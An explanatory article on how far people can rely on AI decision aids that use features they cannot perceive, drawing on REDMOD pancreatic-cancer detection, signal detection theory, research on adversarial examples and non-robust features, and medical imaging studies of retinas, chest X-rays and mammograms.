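# Human reliance on AI advice based on features the user cannot perceive

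## What is a feature that the user cannot perceive?

Some machine-learning systems base their advice on patterns that their users cannot detect. A feature is any measurable pattern in an input, such as a scan or a recording, that a system can use to make a prediction. An imperceptible feature is one that the user cannot find in the input even when looking for it. Psychologists who study automation call the advising machine a decision aid, or aid. A person relies on the aid when its output changes what they decide. Much of the evidence on such reliance comes from medicine, where a later diagnosis can show whether the machine was right.

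REDMOD, a computer program that analyses abdominal CT scans, can return a high risk score for pancreatic cancer when a radiologist sees a normal pancreas in the same scan. BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers* reports that the study of the program used scans from 219 patients whom radiologists had judged free of disease, but who were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer between three months and about three years later. In an independent test, according to *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, the program flagged 73% of the scans from future cancer patients, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis. It also flagged about 19% of the scans from people who did not develop the disease. The study was retrospective, so it does not show whether using the program would have improved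 any patient's outcome. Its senior author, the Mayo Clinic radiologist Ajit Goenka, told GI & Hepatology News, in *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT more than a year*, that the relevant information "exists below the threshold of human visual perception". If he is right, a radiologist who receives a high score cannot see the information in the scan that led to it.

### Three ways in which a feature can escape the user

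Some features are too subtle for human senses to detect. REDMOD works mainly from texture, the fine arrangement of light and dark within the image of the organ. *Early Detection of Pancreatic Cancer*, an overview of the field, explains one standard texture measure, the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which records how often pairs of pixel intensities occur in a given spatial relationship. For example, a strip of four pixels running light, dark, light, dark has the same average brightness as one running light, light, dark, dark, but neighbouring pixels differ three times in the first strip and only once in the second. This difference is easy to see in four pixels, but in a scan with thousands of pixels and many shades of grey, a slight shift in such counts can leave the picture looking the same.

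In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) suggests two reasons why people miss patterns like this. Their eyesight may not be sharp enough, or they may be unable to grasp a pattern that spreads across the whole image, even though every part of it is visible. Magnification would help only with the first problem. Buckner is writing about non-robust features, which predict the label but can be reversed by a change too small for people to notice. His two reasons apply equally well to texture in a scan.

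Other features are visible, but the user has never learned to recognise them. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared certified airport screeners with novices on the same task, and the screeners scored 2.31 on detection against 1.32 for the novices. A novice may not recognise a shape that a screener identifies as a weapon. Features of this kind are imperceptible only to some people, and training may make them perceptible.

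Signs that people can see but sometimes overlook are not imperceptible in the sense used here. *Radiologists’ Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* cites reviews of old scans that found irregular tissue and a loss of the normal fatty marbling up to 34 months before diagnosis, and notes that even experienced radiologists can miss early signs. A radiologist who knows these signs but misses them could find them on a second look. GI & Hepatology News reports that REDMOD's developers made a similar distinction between missed cancers and "visually occult" ones, which show no discernible mass even when an expert reviews the scan again. However, a scan without a discernible mass may still contain subtler signs that a person could see.

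A feature can also reach the aid through a channel that the user lacks. For example, a chemical test may detect a substance that does not change how a blood sample looks. Neither sharper eyesight nor more practice would let a doctor see it.

Colour vision is an everyday example of a missing perceptual channel. Most people have three types of colour-sensitive cone cell in the retina. Buckner gives the example of tetrachromats, the many animals and few humans who have four, and who can see a vivid patch in a bird's plumage where other people see a bland one. Jordan, Deeb and colleagues (2010), in *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, looked for human tetrachromats among women who carry a gene for a mild colour-vision deficiency, because their retinas should contain a fourth type of cone. In one test, participants saw three brief lights in a row, two pure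 orange and one a mixture of red and green, and had to pick out the mixture. At a certain ratio of red to green, the mixture looks the same as the orange to ordinary viewers, and around that ratio the control participants and almost all of the carriers made errors. One carrier made no errors at any ratio, and she made none when the researchers tested her again two months later.

The researchers could score her answers without seeing what she saw, because they had set the lights. She would have been right only one time in three by guessing. People can therefore establish that someone perceives a difference without perceiving it themselves.

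Jordan and Mollon's review *Tetrachromacy* stresses that a fourth type of cone does not guarantee a fourth dimension of colour, because later stages of visual processing must also receive its signal separately. Nobody yet knows whether seeing this extra dimension brings any advantage, the review adds, though Jordan and Mollon have speculated from anecdotes that skin tone may carry signs of illness. Suppose a tetrachromat tells a friend that his skin has an unhealthy tint, which he cannot see in the mirror. Her success with the orange lights is good evidence that she sees a contrast he cannot, but it is no evidence that the contrast is associated with disease.

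### How this differs from opacity

Imperceptibility is a separate problem from opacity, a common complaint about machine-learning models. A model is opaque when nobody can follow the steps by which it gets from an input to a verdict. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a neural network that labels photographs of animals may contain millions of numerical settings that no one can interpret, but if it labels a picture "panda", the user can look at the picture and see the evidence for that label.

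A feature can also be explicitly defined and still be one the user cannot perceive. REDMOD's 40 texture features, for example, have explicit definitions. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* reports that most of them come from versions of the scan that a mathematical filter has separated into finer and coarser detail. A much simpler hypothetical aid might compute a single texture count and raise an alert whenever the count passed a fixed value. Its complete documentation would fit on one line, and a radiologist could understand it, repeat the calculation on a computer and still see a normal pancreas on the scan.

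Buckner discusses another concern called opacity, which is ignorance of how the patterns inside a model connect to the phenomenon under study. Documentation can leave this connection unexplained. For example, a doctor may know exactly what a texture formula counts without knowing why an early tumour would change the count.

When a feature is imperceptible, the user cannot check the evidence case by case. If an aid marks a visible spot on a scan, the radiologist can look at the spot, recognise a harmless fold of tissue and dismiss the alert. Over many cases, these checks catch some of the aid's mistakes. If the aid responds to an invisible texture pattern instead, a true alert looks the same as a false one. Buckner writes of such features that we "cannot certify their provenance using our own perceptual and cognitive faculties". The pattern might come from the disease, or it might be an artefact,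 a regular pattern that arises from the way the instrument or the model interacts with the world.

A doctor can still weigh the patient's age and symptoms, or order a confirmatory test that people can read and that settles whether the alert was right. Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that breast and lung screening have established steps for resolving borderline findings, but that nobody has yet defined the equivalent for pancreatic alerts from an aid such as REDMOD. Beyond that, the doctor has only statistical evidence about the aid, from its performance on other people's scans.

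### Measuring how well an aid performs

The hit rate, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of true cases that an aid flags. REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 test scans from future cancer patients, a hit rate of 73%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-cases that the aid flags, or one minus specificity. REDMOD flagged about 81 of the 430 test scans from people without the disease, a false-alarm rate of 19%.

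A hit rate or a false-alarm rate means little alone, because an aid that flags everyone has a perfect hit rate. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* explains the trade-off through a doctor deciding whom to send to a specialist. The doctor forms an impression of each patient's need and refers those whose need seems to exceed a threshold. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fall as the threshold rises. A doctor can therefore change both rates without getting any better at telling who needs a specialist.

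Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies such judgements, separates skill from threshold with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the standard formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. For an aid with a hit rate of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14, z(0.82) is about 0.92 and z(0.14) is about −1.08, so d′ is 0.92 + 1.08, or 2.0. This means that the evidence for an average true case is two standard deviations above the evidence for an average non-case. The same aid would have a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.07 with a stricter threshold, or 0.93 and 0.31 with a laxer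 one, but its d′ would still be about 2. A d′ of 0 means performance at chance, and Bartlett and McCarley describe 5 as near perfect. The formula assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for cases and non-cases, which real data may only roughly satisfy.

By this measure REDMOD's d′ is about 1.5. The same calculation bears on the claim that the cancers were invisible. In a blinded comparison, two specialist radiologists had a hit rate of 38.9%. That alone does not show that they perceived anything, since flagging 39% of all scans at random would give the same rate. But GI & Hepatology News notes that in some comparisons the radiologists had higher specificity than the program. If their false-alarm rate was below the program's 19%, their d′ was above roughly 0.6, which is weak but better than chance. Some of the scans probably contained something a trained eye could use,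 and "imperceptible" would then describe only part of what the program detects.

Many aids give a probability instead of a yes or no. These probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70 of every 100 patients assigned a 70% risk have the disease. Calibration differs from d′. If 13% of patients have a disease, an aid that assigns every patient a 13% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

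Calibration can also fail when an aid is used on a new population. About 13% of the people in REDMOD's test set went on to develop cancer. Of the roughly 127 people REDMOD flagged, 46 (36%) did. In a population of 10,000 where 100 people had the disease, the same hit and false-alarm rates would yield 73 true alerts and about 1,870 false ones, so less than 4% of alerts would be correct. A doctor who still treated each alert as a 36% risk would overestimate the risk ninefold.

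The last term is conditional independence. The human's and the aid's judgements are conditionally independent if, among true cases, knowing whether the human erred doesn't help predict whether the aid erred, and the same holds separately among non-cases. For example, a doctor might miss 20 of 100 patients with cancer, and the aid might miss 30. Under conditional independence, the aid misses 30% of the 20 patients the doctor missed, so both miss 6. If the same scans are hard for both, the aid might miss all 20.

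Examiners who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026) had six examiners judge images of 149 salivary-gland lesions without seeing one another's ratings. All six gave the same wrong answer in four cases. If each had erred independently on 30% of the lesions, the expected number of unanimous errors would be about 0.1. This estimate is rough because error rates can differ between benign and malignant lesions, but the gap is large. An aid that uses a feature its user cannot see is more likely to make different mistakes from the user. It may still fail on the same patients, since a very early tumour might barely change either the organ's visible outline or its invisible texture.

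The doctor with a normal-looking scan and a high risk score therefore faces three questions. Does the pattern behind the score carry information about the disease? If so, how much should the score change a judgement based on what the doctor can see? And since the doctor cannot inspect the pattern, what track record would justify relying on it?

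## Do features that people cannot perceive carry real information?

Photographs of everyday objects are convenient for testing this, because researchers can edit every pixel and anyone can see what a picture shows. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In a well-known case that Buckner describes, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People still saw a panda, but the network now labelled the picture a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence.

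An altered image that fools one network often fools others with a different design and different training images, and they often give it the same wrong label. Many researchers attribute such errors to overfitting, but that does not easily explain the shared mistakes, since each network should have memorised different accidents of its own training images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict what the photograph shows. They argue that networks learn these patterns, which people cannot see, and that an attacker can reverse them.

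### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 when there are two classes, such as dog and cat. They rescale every feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is then useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here E means the average over all the labelled images that the same source could produce. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. ρ (rho) is a positive number that measures how useful the feature is. For example, if a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 65% of images, the average product is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3.

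A feature is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst small change that anyone could make to each image:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

In this formula, δ (delta) is a change to the image, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make, which researchers usually limit to ones people would not notice. The term "inf" means the lowest value that any of these changes can produce. The average of these lowest values must be at least γ (gamma), another positive number. Suppose an attacker can shift the feature from the last example by 0.1. Its average falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so it is robustly useful. If the attacker can shift it by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature tends to indicate the wrong class, which makes it a useful, non-robust feature.

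A tiny change to each pixel can have such a large effect because the effects add up. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked this out for linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values. For example, a feature might add some of a photograph's 3,072 colour values and subtract the rest. An attacker who changes every value by 0.01, in whichever direction lowers the total, lowers it by about 31. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.6.

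Ordinary training rewards a network for using whatever correlates with the label, so it doesn't steer the network away from non-robust features. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

### Training a network on labels that look wrong

To find out whether non-robust features carry information on their own, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which these were the only features that pointed to the right answer. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as birds, cats, deer and trucks. The experiment had four steps:

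1. They trained a network on the ordinary photographs with their correct labels.
2. They chose a target class for each training photograph and altered the photograph slightly, until the network assigned it to that class. For example, they might alter a bird until the network labelled it a cat.
3. They changed the photograph's label to the target class. To a person, the training set now contained a picture of a bird with the label "cat".
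4. They trained a new network from scratch on these relabelled pictures, and tested it on ordinary photographs that neither network had seen in training.

Each alteration would change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by less than 1% of its range if spread evenly over the image.

The target class was random in one version of the experiment and followed a fixed rule in the other, so that every bird was labeled "cat" and every cat "deer". The fixed rule makes the visible features misleading, because a network that learned to label bird shapes "cat" would call ordinary birds cats and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The researchers repeated both versions on a larger set of animal photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine groups. The table gives the share of ordinary test photographs that each network classified correctly.

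| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target class set by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, every training image labelled "cat" was a bird with a faint pattern added, yet the new network still classified many ordinary cats correctly.

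In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to keep only the robust features. They started with a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which an attacker keeps altering the training images so that the network learns not to depend on features that small changes can reverse. For each training photograph, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until this network's internal response to it matched its response to the training photograph. They then gave the adjusted photograph the training photograph's label. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way correctly classified 85.4% of unaltered test photographs and 48.2% of those that an attacker had altered. A network trained on the ordinary photographs correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered test photographs, but only 4.5% under the same attack.

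They also repeated this procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The resulting pictures tended to look like the unrelated photographs used as starting points, so most of the labels would look wrong to a person. A network trained on these pictures still scored 87.7% on unaltered photographs, but less than 1% under attack.

### Could the information have come from the first network?

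In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on this work, along with the team's replies. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network had learned from the first network. The new network was given no correct labels, but the first network had trained on 50,000 of them, and its responses determined how each photograph was altered. Training one network to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and Wallace regarded the experiment as an unusual case of it.

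He showed that distillation can work through wrong labels, without altering the images. He trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of the test photographs correctly, and used it to relabel the training photographs. He then discarded every photograph it had labelled correctly. A new network trained only on the remaining 18,768 photographs, all wrongly labelled, still classified 49.7% of the ordinary test set correctly. In another experiment, he used a network that recognised handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures then recognised 91% of real digits.

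In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that the new network learns features from the old one, and replied that this was their own hypothesis. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks and failed on ordinary photographs. They suggested that in Wallace's experiment, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network could then learn to associate green with frogs from the mislabelled horse.

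This reply answers the claim that distillation explains the result away, but the example also partly supports Wallace. The green background is visible, so a network can learn visible features from labels that look absurd. Successful training on such labels therefore does not by itself show that the useful features were imperceptible.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether visible features could account for the result. He trained a simple classifier on the same altered photographs, using only features he could prove to be robust. With random target classes, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set, so some of the original result probably came from faint traces of robust features in the alterations. With the fixed rule, it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, even though it is the lower of the two original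 results.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. He searched for alterations that would fool one network while leaving ten others' classifications unchanged. In one set of tests, these alterations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network in the intended way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations of the same size. When he repeated the relabelling experiment, a network trained on his altered photographs learned the visible shapes under their wrong labels. It classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on the standard alterations.

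He also built a dataset with no hidden pattern. The images were entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of them had the wrong label. A simple rule based on brightness would resist even large changes to an image. But overfitting made a network that had memorised the wrong labels so sensitive that a change about one-ninetieth the size of what the simple rule could withstand reversed its classification of almost every test image.

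Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. The two results are compatible, and together they show that a network's sensitivity to an invisible change is not evidence that the change carries information. A better test is whether the pattern helps classify new cases. Standard adversarial alterations pass this test, but Nakkiran's do not.

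### What a useful, non-robust feature might consist of

Goh found two ways to construct a feature that meets the formal definition. One is an "ensemble", which combines many weak features. For example, if 101 faint patterns each indicate the right class 55% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time. A person might examine any one of these patterns and reasonably dismiss it as noise.

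A "containment" mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Suppose a score combines the visible size of a tumour with random flicker from the scanner. The score predicts disease because it includes the tumour's size, and an attacker can reverse the prediction by exaggerating the flicker. The score meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, but a doctor who can already see the tumour learns nothing new from it.

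Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition includes containments, but argued that the fixed-rule experiment rules them out. An attack on a containment would reverse only its useless part. The useful part would still be paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would fail on ordinary photographs. Their network succeeded, so at least some of what it learned must have been more like an ensemble.

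### Do the features survive a change of training method?

All of these networks learned by matching images to labels, which is called supervised learning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features would also help networks that learn without labels. They trained some networks to recognise altered copies of the same image, others to fill in missing patches, and others to remove added noise. They then attached a simple classifier to each network and measured how well it identified what a picture showed.

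Li and colleagues trained these networks on sets of pictures that kept only robust or only non-robust features, made in the same way as those in the companion experiment. They divided each method's resulting accuracy by its accuracy with ordinary photographs. The lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features. They concluded that non-robust features are not "really useful", and compared them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that triggers a particular label because someone planted it in the training data.

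The comparison with a backdoor seems too strong. Someone has to plant a backdoor, but nobody had added anything to the photographs that the networks classified in the original experiment. A network that learns by filling in missing patches may also gain little from a faint pattern, even if that pattern reliably separates cats from dogs. However, the robust features also came from supervised networks, and they kept most of their usefulness under the other methods. The usefulness of the non-robust features depended much more on how the network learned.

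### The superposition account

A more recent explanation attributes the problem to how networks store features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the common assumption that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but a network can store more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then also slightly activates others.

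This interference does little harm while few features are active at once, but an attacker can exploit it. If 100 features each overlap with the feature for "gibbon" by 0.1, raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to "gibbon", but raising all of them by 0.1 adds 1. The alteration looks like noise because the 100 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "gibbon".

Gorton and Lewis tested this in small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, they could measure superposition only indirectly. They trained a second model to reconstruct the network's internal activity from a small number of features, which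 should be easier when there is less superposition. The reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained networks. They could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not show that superposition made this network vulnerable.

On this account, the relabelling experiment works because the alterations contain interfering combinations of the network's useful internal circuits. The experiment would then be weaker evidence about the photographs themselves. An alteration that makes the network label a cat as a deer might activate its detector for antlers, a feature people can see, without copying any faint pattern from real photographs of deer.

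Another kind of experiment avoids this problem. Engstrom and colleagues discuss work by other researchers, who trained networks on only the high-frequency component of photographs, the fine detail that remains after a filter removes the broad shapes. The filtered pictures look meaningless to people, but the networks learned to classify them correctly. The experiment used no attack and no first network, so distillation and superposition cannot explain the result. It is simpler evidence that photographs contain predictive detail that people do not recognise.

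### Artefacts

A pattern can predict something without being a property of it. When a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch because the train's motion compresses the sound waves in front of it and stretches those behind, which is called the Doppler effect. A listener can tell from the drop that the train has passed and, if they understand the effect, can use the shift to work out the train's speed. The horn itself has not changed, though a listener who did not know about the effect might conclude that it had.

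Buckner argues that some non-robust features may be artefacts of this kind, and that the debate over whether they are "signal" or "noise" overlooks this possibility. For example, cycling through one forest in Germany on sunny days gave him visual migraines, probably because of the light flickering between the trees. He had them nowhere else in Germany, so during that time they predicted his location perfectly. But the jagged pattern he saw was not a feature of the forest, and treating the migraine would not have changed the forest.

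While conditions stay the same, an artefact may be good enough for someone who wants only a prediction, but it can become unreliable when they change. If Buckner had begun taking medicine, the migraines might have stopped predicting the forest, and he would have had no reason to expect this without knowing their cause.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined a new colour word, "grue", to mean "green before time t or blue after time t". If t is in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second statement implies that emeralds will be blue after t. Everyone expects them to be green, and Goodman asked what justifies that expectation.

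Goodman argued that "grue" is not artificial merely because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition must mention one depends on which words a person starts with. If "bleen" means blue before t and green after it, then a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue before t, but bleen afterwards". He concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classification. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a more reassuring explanation, that evolution shaped human perception and certain features seem natural because noticing them helped people's ancestors survive. This gives people some reason to trust that such features will stay reliable.

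That reassurance does not extend to a feature that no human ancestor could see. A texture that has matched a disease in every past scan might continue to match it, or might stop when the hospital buys a new scanner, and the past scans are consistent with both possibilities. Nakkiran makes a similar point about the formal definition of a non-robust feature, arguing that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so we cannot use the data to distinguish them.

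Quine expected mature sciences to replace the innate human sense of similarity with whatever features led to successful theories, even if those features did not seem natural. Buckner suggests that neural networks might offer another way to find such features, if researchers can learn to recognise which ones are artefacts.

### Checking with differently built models

One of Buckner's proposals is triangulation, which he borrows from sociology. Sociologists often have no survey method that they fully trust, so they ask the same question in several ways and give more weight to an answer that keeps coming up. Machine-learning researchers could likewise train differently built models on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one design. But Buckner notes that nobody knows which differences in design matter, so researchers may vary the wrong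 ones.

The experiments already described partly test this, with mixed results. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on the altered photographs, and all five learned something that carried over to ordinary photographs. The designs that learned most were also fooled most often by the original attacks, which suggests that they used similar features. Non-robust features therefore remain useful to some degree when the network design changes. When Li and colleagues changed the training method instead, the features lost most of their usefulness.

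Triangulation also cannot rule out accidental patterns in shared training data, however varied the models are. Models that learn from the same images can all learn a pattern created by how people collected those images. In medical images, this might be a scanner's mark that happens to be common among sick patients.

Buckner also suggests testing features by intervention. If changing a feature changes what it predicts, the feature is probably not a mere artefact. For example, if scientists could use a pattern in a protein to make it fold in a chosen way, this would be strong evidence that the pattern was real. This test would be harder to apply to a texture in a CT scan, because editing the image does not change the patient.

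### What this means for a user

These experiments give a user good reason to believe that an imperceptible feature can carry information, but they do not show that the information will add to what the user already knows. People can recognise a cat without help, so a faint pattern that also indicates "cat" would improve their judgement only if it helped with the photographs they get wrong, and none of these experiments tested whether it does.

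These results also do not show that a feature will keep working in a new setting. Usefulness is defined as an average over images from one source, and the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. The same texture could match the diagnosis in 65% of scans at one hospital, for a usefulness of 0.3, and in 50% of scans at another, for a usefulness of 0.

Hospitals do not normally have to worry about attackers altering scans pixel by pixel. Random noise is less dangerous than an attack because its effects on a feature that sums many pixels mostly cancel out. But new image-processing software may change every scan in the same direction, and those effects can add up as they do in an attack. The scans might look the same to the radiologist, who would have no visible warning that the meaning of the aid's scores had changed.

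## Which medical signals do machines read that experts miss?

Medical images are a better test than everyday photographs of whether people can learn anything new from faint patterns. In several studies, a neural network predicted a fact about a patient that experts did not know how to read from the same image.

### Sex, age and heart risk in photographs of the eye

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for damage from diabetes and other diseases. They did not think these photographs showed a patient's sex or could be used to measure age. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on about 13,000 others.

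The measure of success for yes-or-no questions was the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For sex, the AUC was 0.97, which means that given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network would tell which was which about 97 times in 100.

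The networks' estimates of age were off by 3.3 years on average in the larger test group, compared with 7.1 years if everyone were assigned the average age. The networks predicted smoking less well, with an AUC of 0.71, and their estimates of body-mass index were hardly better than guessing the average.

The team also trained a network to predict who would have a major cardiac event within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of SCORE, a European risk calculator that doctors already use. Only 150 patients in the test group had such an event, so both figures are uncertain. The patient's age alone gave an AUC of 0.66. Since a network can estimate age from the retina, this one's predictions may have relied largely on age, which a doctor already knows. The photograph could still help when other information is missing. Poplin and colleagues cite an American registry in which fewer than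 30% of patients had all the data required for a ten-year risk score, mostly because cholesterol results were missing.

The researchers trained smaller networks that produced heat maps showing which parts of the eye most influenced each prediction. Eye doctors then examined 100 images without knowing what each network was predicting. The maps for age and smoking tended to highlight blood vessels, and those for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Heat maps show only location, so an eye doctor who knows that the optic disc differs between men and women still doesn't know what difference to look for.

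The result for age has held up well. *Integrating electrocardiogram and fundus images for early detection of cardiovascular diseases* (2025) describes later networks that estimate age from the retina, including a very accurate one based on 24,366 photographs. Blood pressure has been harder to predict from the retina. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) describes a network that detected high blood pressure with an AUC of only 0.65, even after the researchers isolated the blood vessels in each image.

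Doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to measure how strongly a heart pumps, but Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect weak pumping from only an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Later trials gave doctors the results of such networks.

### Recorded race in X-rays

Radiologists commonly assume that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. They trained each network on one of three large collections and tested it on the other two, where the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98.

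The team tested several ordinary explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of no more than 0.55, the patients' diagnoses gave no more than 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Networks still scored at least 0.94 after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images to remove information about bone density. The AUC fell to 0.75 when they trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group. Disease may therefore explain part of the result, but balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which can also make a network less accurate.

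The researchers then filtered out the broad shapes in the images until the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray, but networks trained on these images still predicted race. Networks also predicted race from heavily blurred images, and when images were divided into a three-by-three grid, one square was in most cases enough for almost full accuracy. The information seems to be spread throughout the image, and the team never identified what it was.

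Other studies have not always reproduced the result. Gichoya and colleagues discuss one that used 1,296 chest X-rays and reached an AUC of 0.66, and they suggest its training method may explain the lower score. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks trained at one institution could predict age and sex at another, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well to the other institution. The study concludes that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differed between the groups. The finding is well supported for chest X-rays but may not apply to every kind of medical image.

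An aid that reported a patient's race would rarely tell a doctor anything new. A greater concern is that an aid built for another purpose might use race without anyone noticing. Suppose doctors have often failed to diagnose a lung disease in Black patients, so these patients' records wrongly describe them as healthy. A network trained on those records could learn to give Black patients lower scores for the disease. A radiologist looking at the X-ray would not see the feature that lowered the score.

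### Fine detail in mammograms

Unlike sex or race, breast cancer is something radiologists look for in images. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether networks detect it using the same features as radiologists. They blurred mammograms (breast X-rays) and measured how much each degree of blur affected the judgements of ten radiologists and five networks.

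Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up the broad shapes, and high-frequency waves make up edges and specks. The researchers' filter weakened each wave by a factor that depended on its frequency, D, and on a cutoff, D₀:

exp( −D² / 2D₀² )

A wave at the cutoff frequency keeps 61% of its strength, and a wave at twice that frequency keeps 14%. Lowering the cutoff therefore removes more fine detail.

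Each radiologist read all 720 exams once, with each exam shown at one of nine blur settings chosen at random, because a radiologist who had already seen a sharp version might have remembered it. The networks judged every exam at all nine settings. A statistical model then separated the effect of blur from the difficulty of each exam and the habits of each reader.

Blurring the images made both radiologists and networks worse at judging microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium). It also made the networks worse at judging soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, but had almost no effect on the radiologists. This difference disappeared when the researchers combined the two kinds of lesion. They also asked seven radiologists to mark the most suspicious regions in 120 of the exams. Blurring everything outside those regions harmed the networks' judgements of soft-tissue lesions about as much as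 blurring the whole image. The networks were apparently using fine detail in places that the radiologists did not find suspicious.

However, Makino and colleagues also trained networks on blurred images, and these separated malignant soft-tissue lesions from other cases about as well as the original networks did with sharp images. The fine detail was therefore largely dispensable. The original networks did worse on blurred images mainly because they had been trained only on sharp ones, so their worse performance doesn't show that the fine detail contained a sign of cancer that the radiologists missed.

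The detail was large enough for radiologists to see. Earlier research had found that they notice blur in a mammogram from about 0.4 millimetres, and the difference between radiologists and networks remained at coarser settings than that. But the radiologists may not have learned to recognise the pattern the networks used. The study included only about 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions, so its estimates are less reliable than one might expect from 720 exams.

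### How much does REDMOD see that radiologists do not?

REDMOD, the pancreatic-cancer program, provides more direct evidence of what experts miss. Mayo Clinic, where researchers developed it, confirms the 73% hit rate. The test included only 63 patients later diagnosed with cancer, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 82%.

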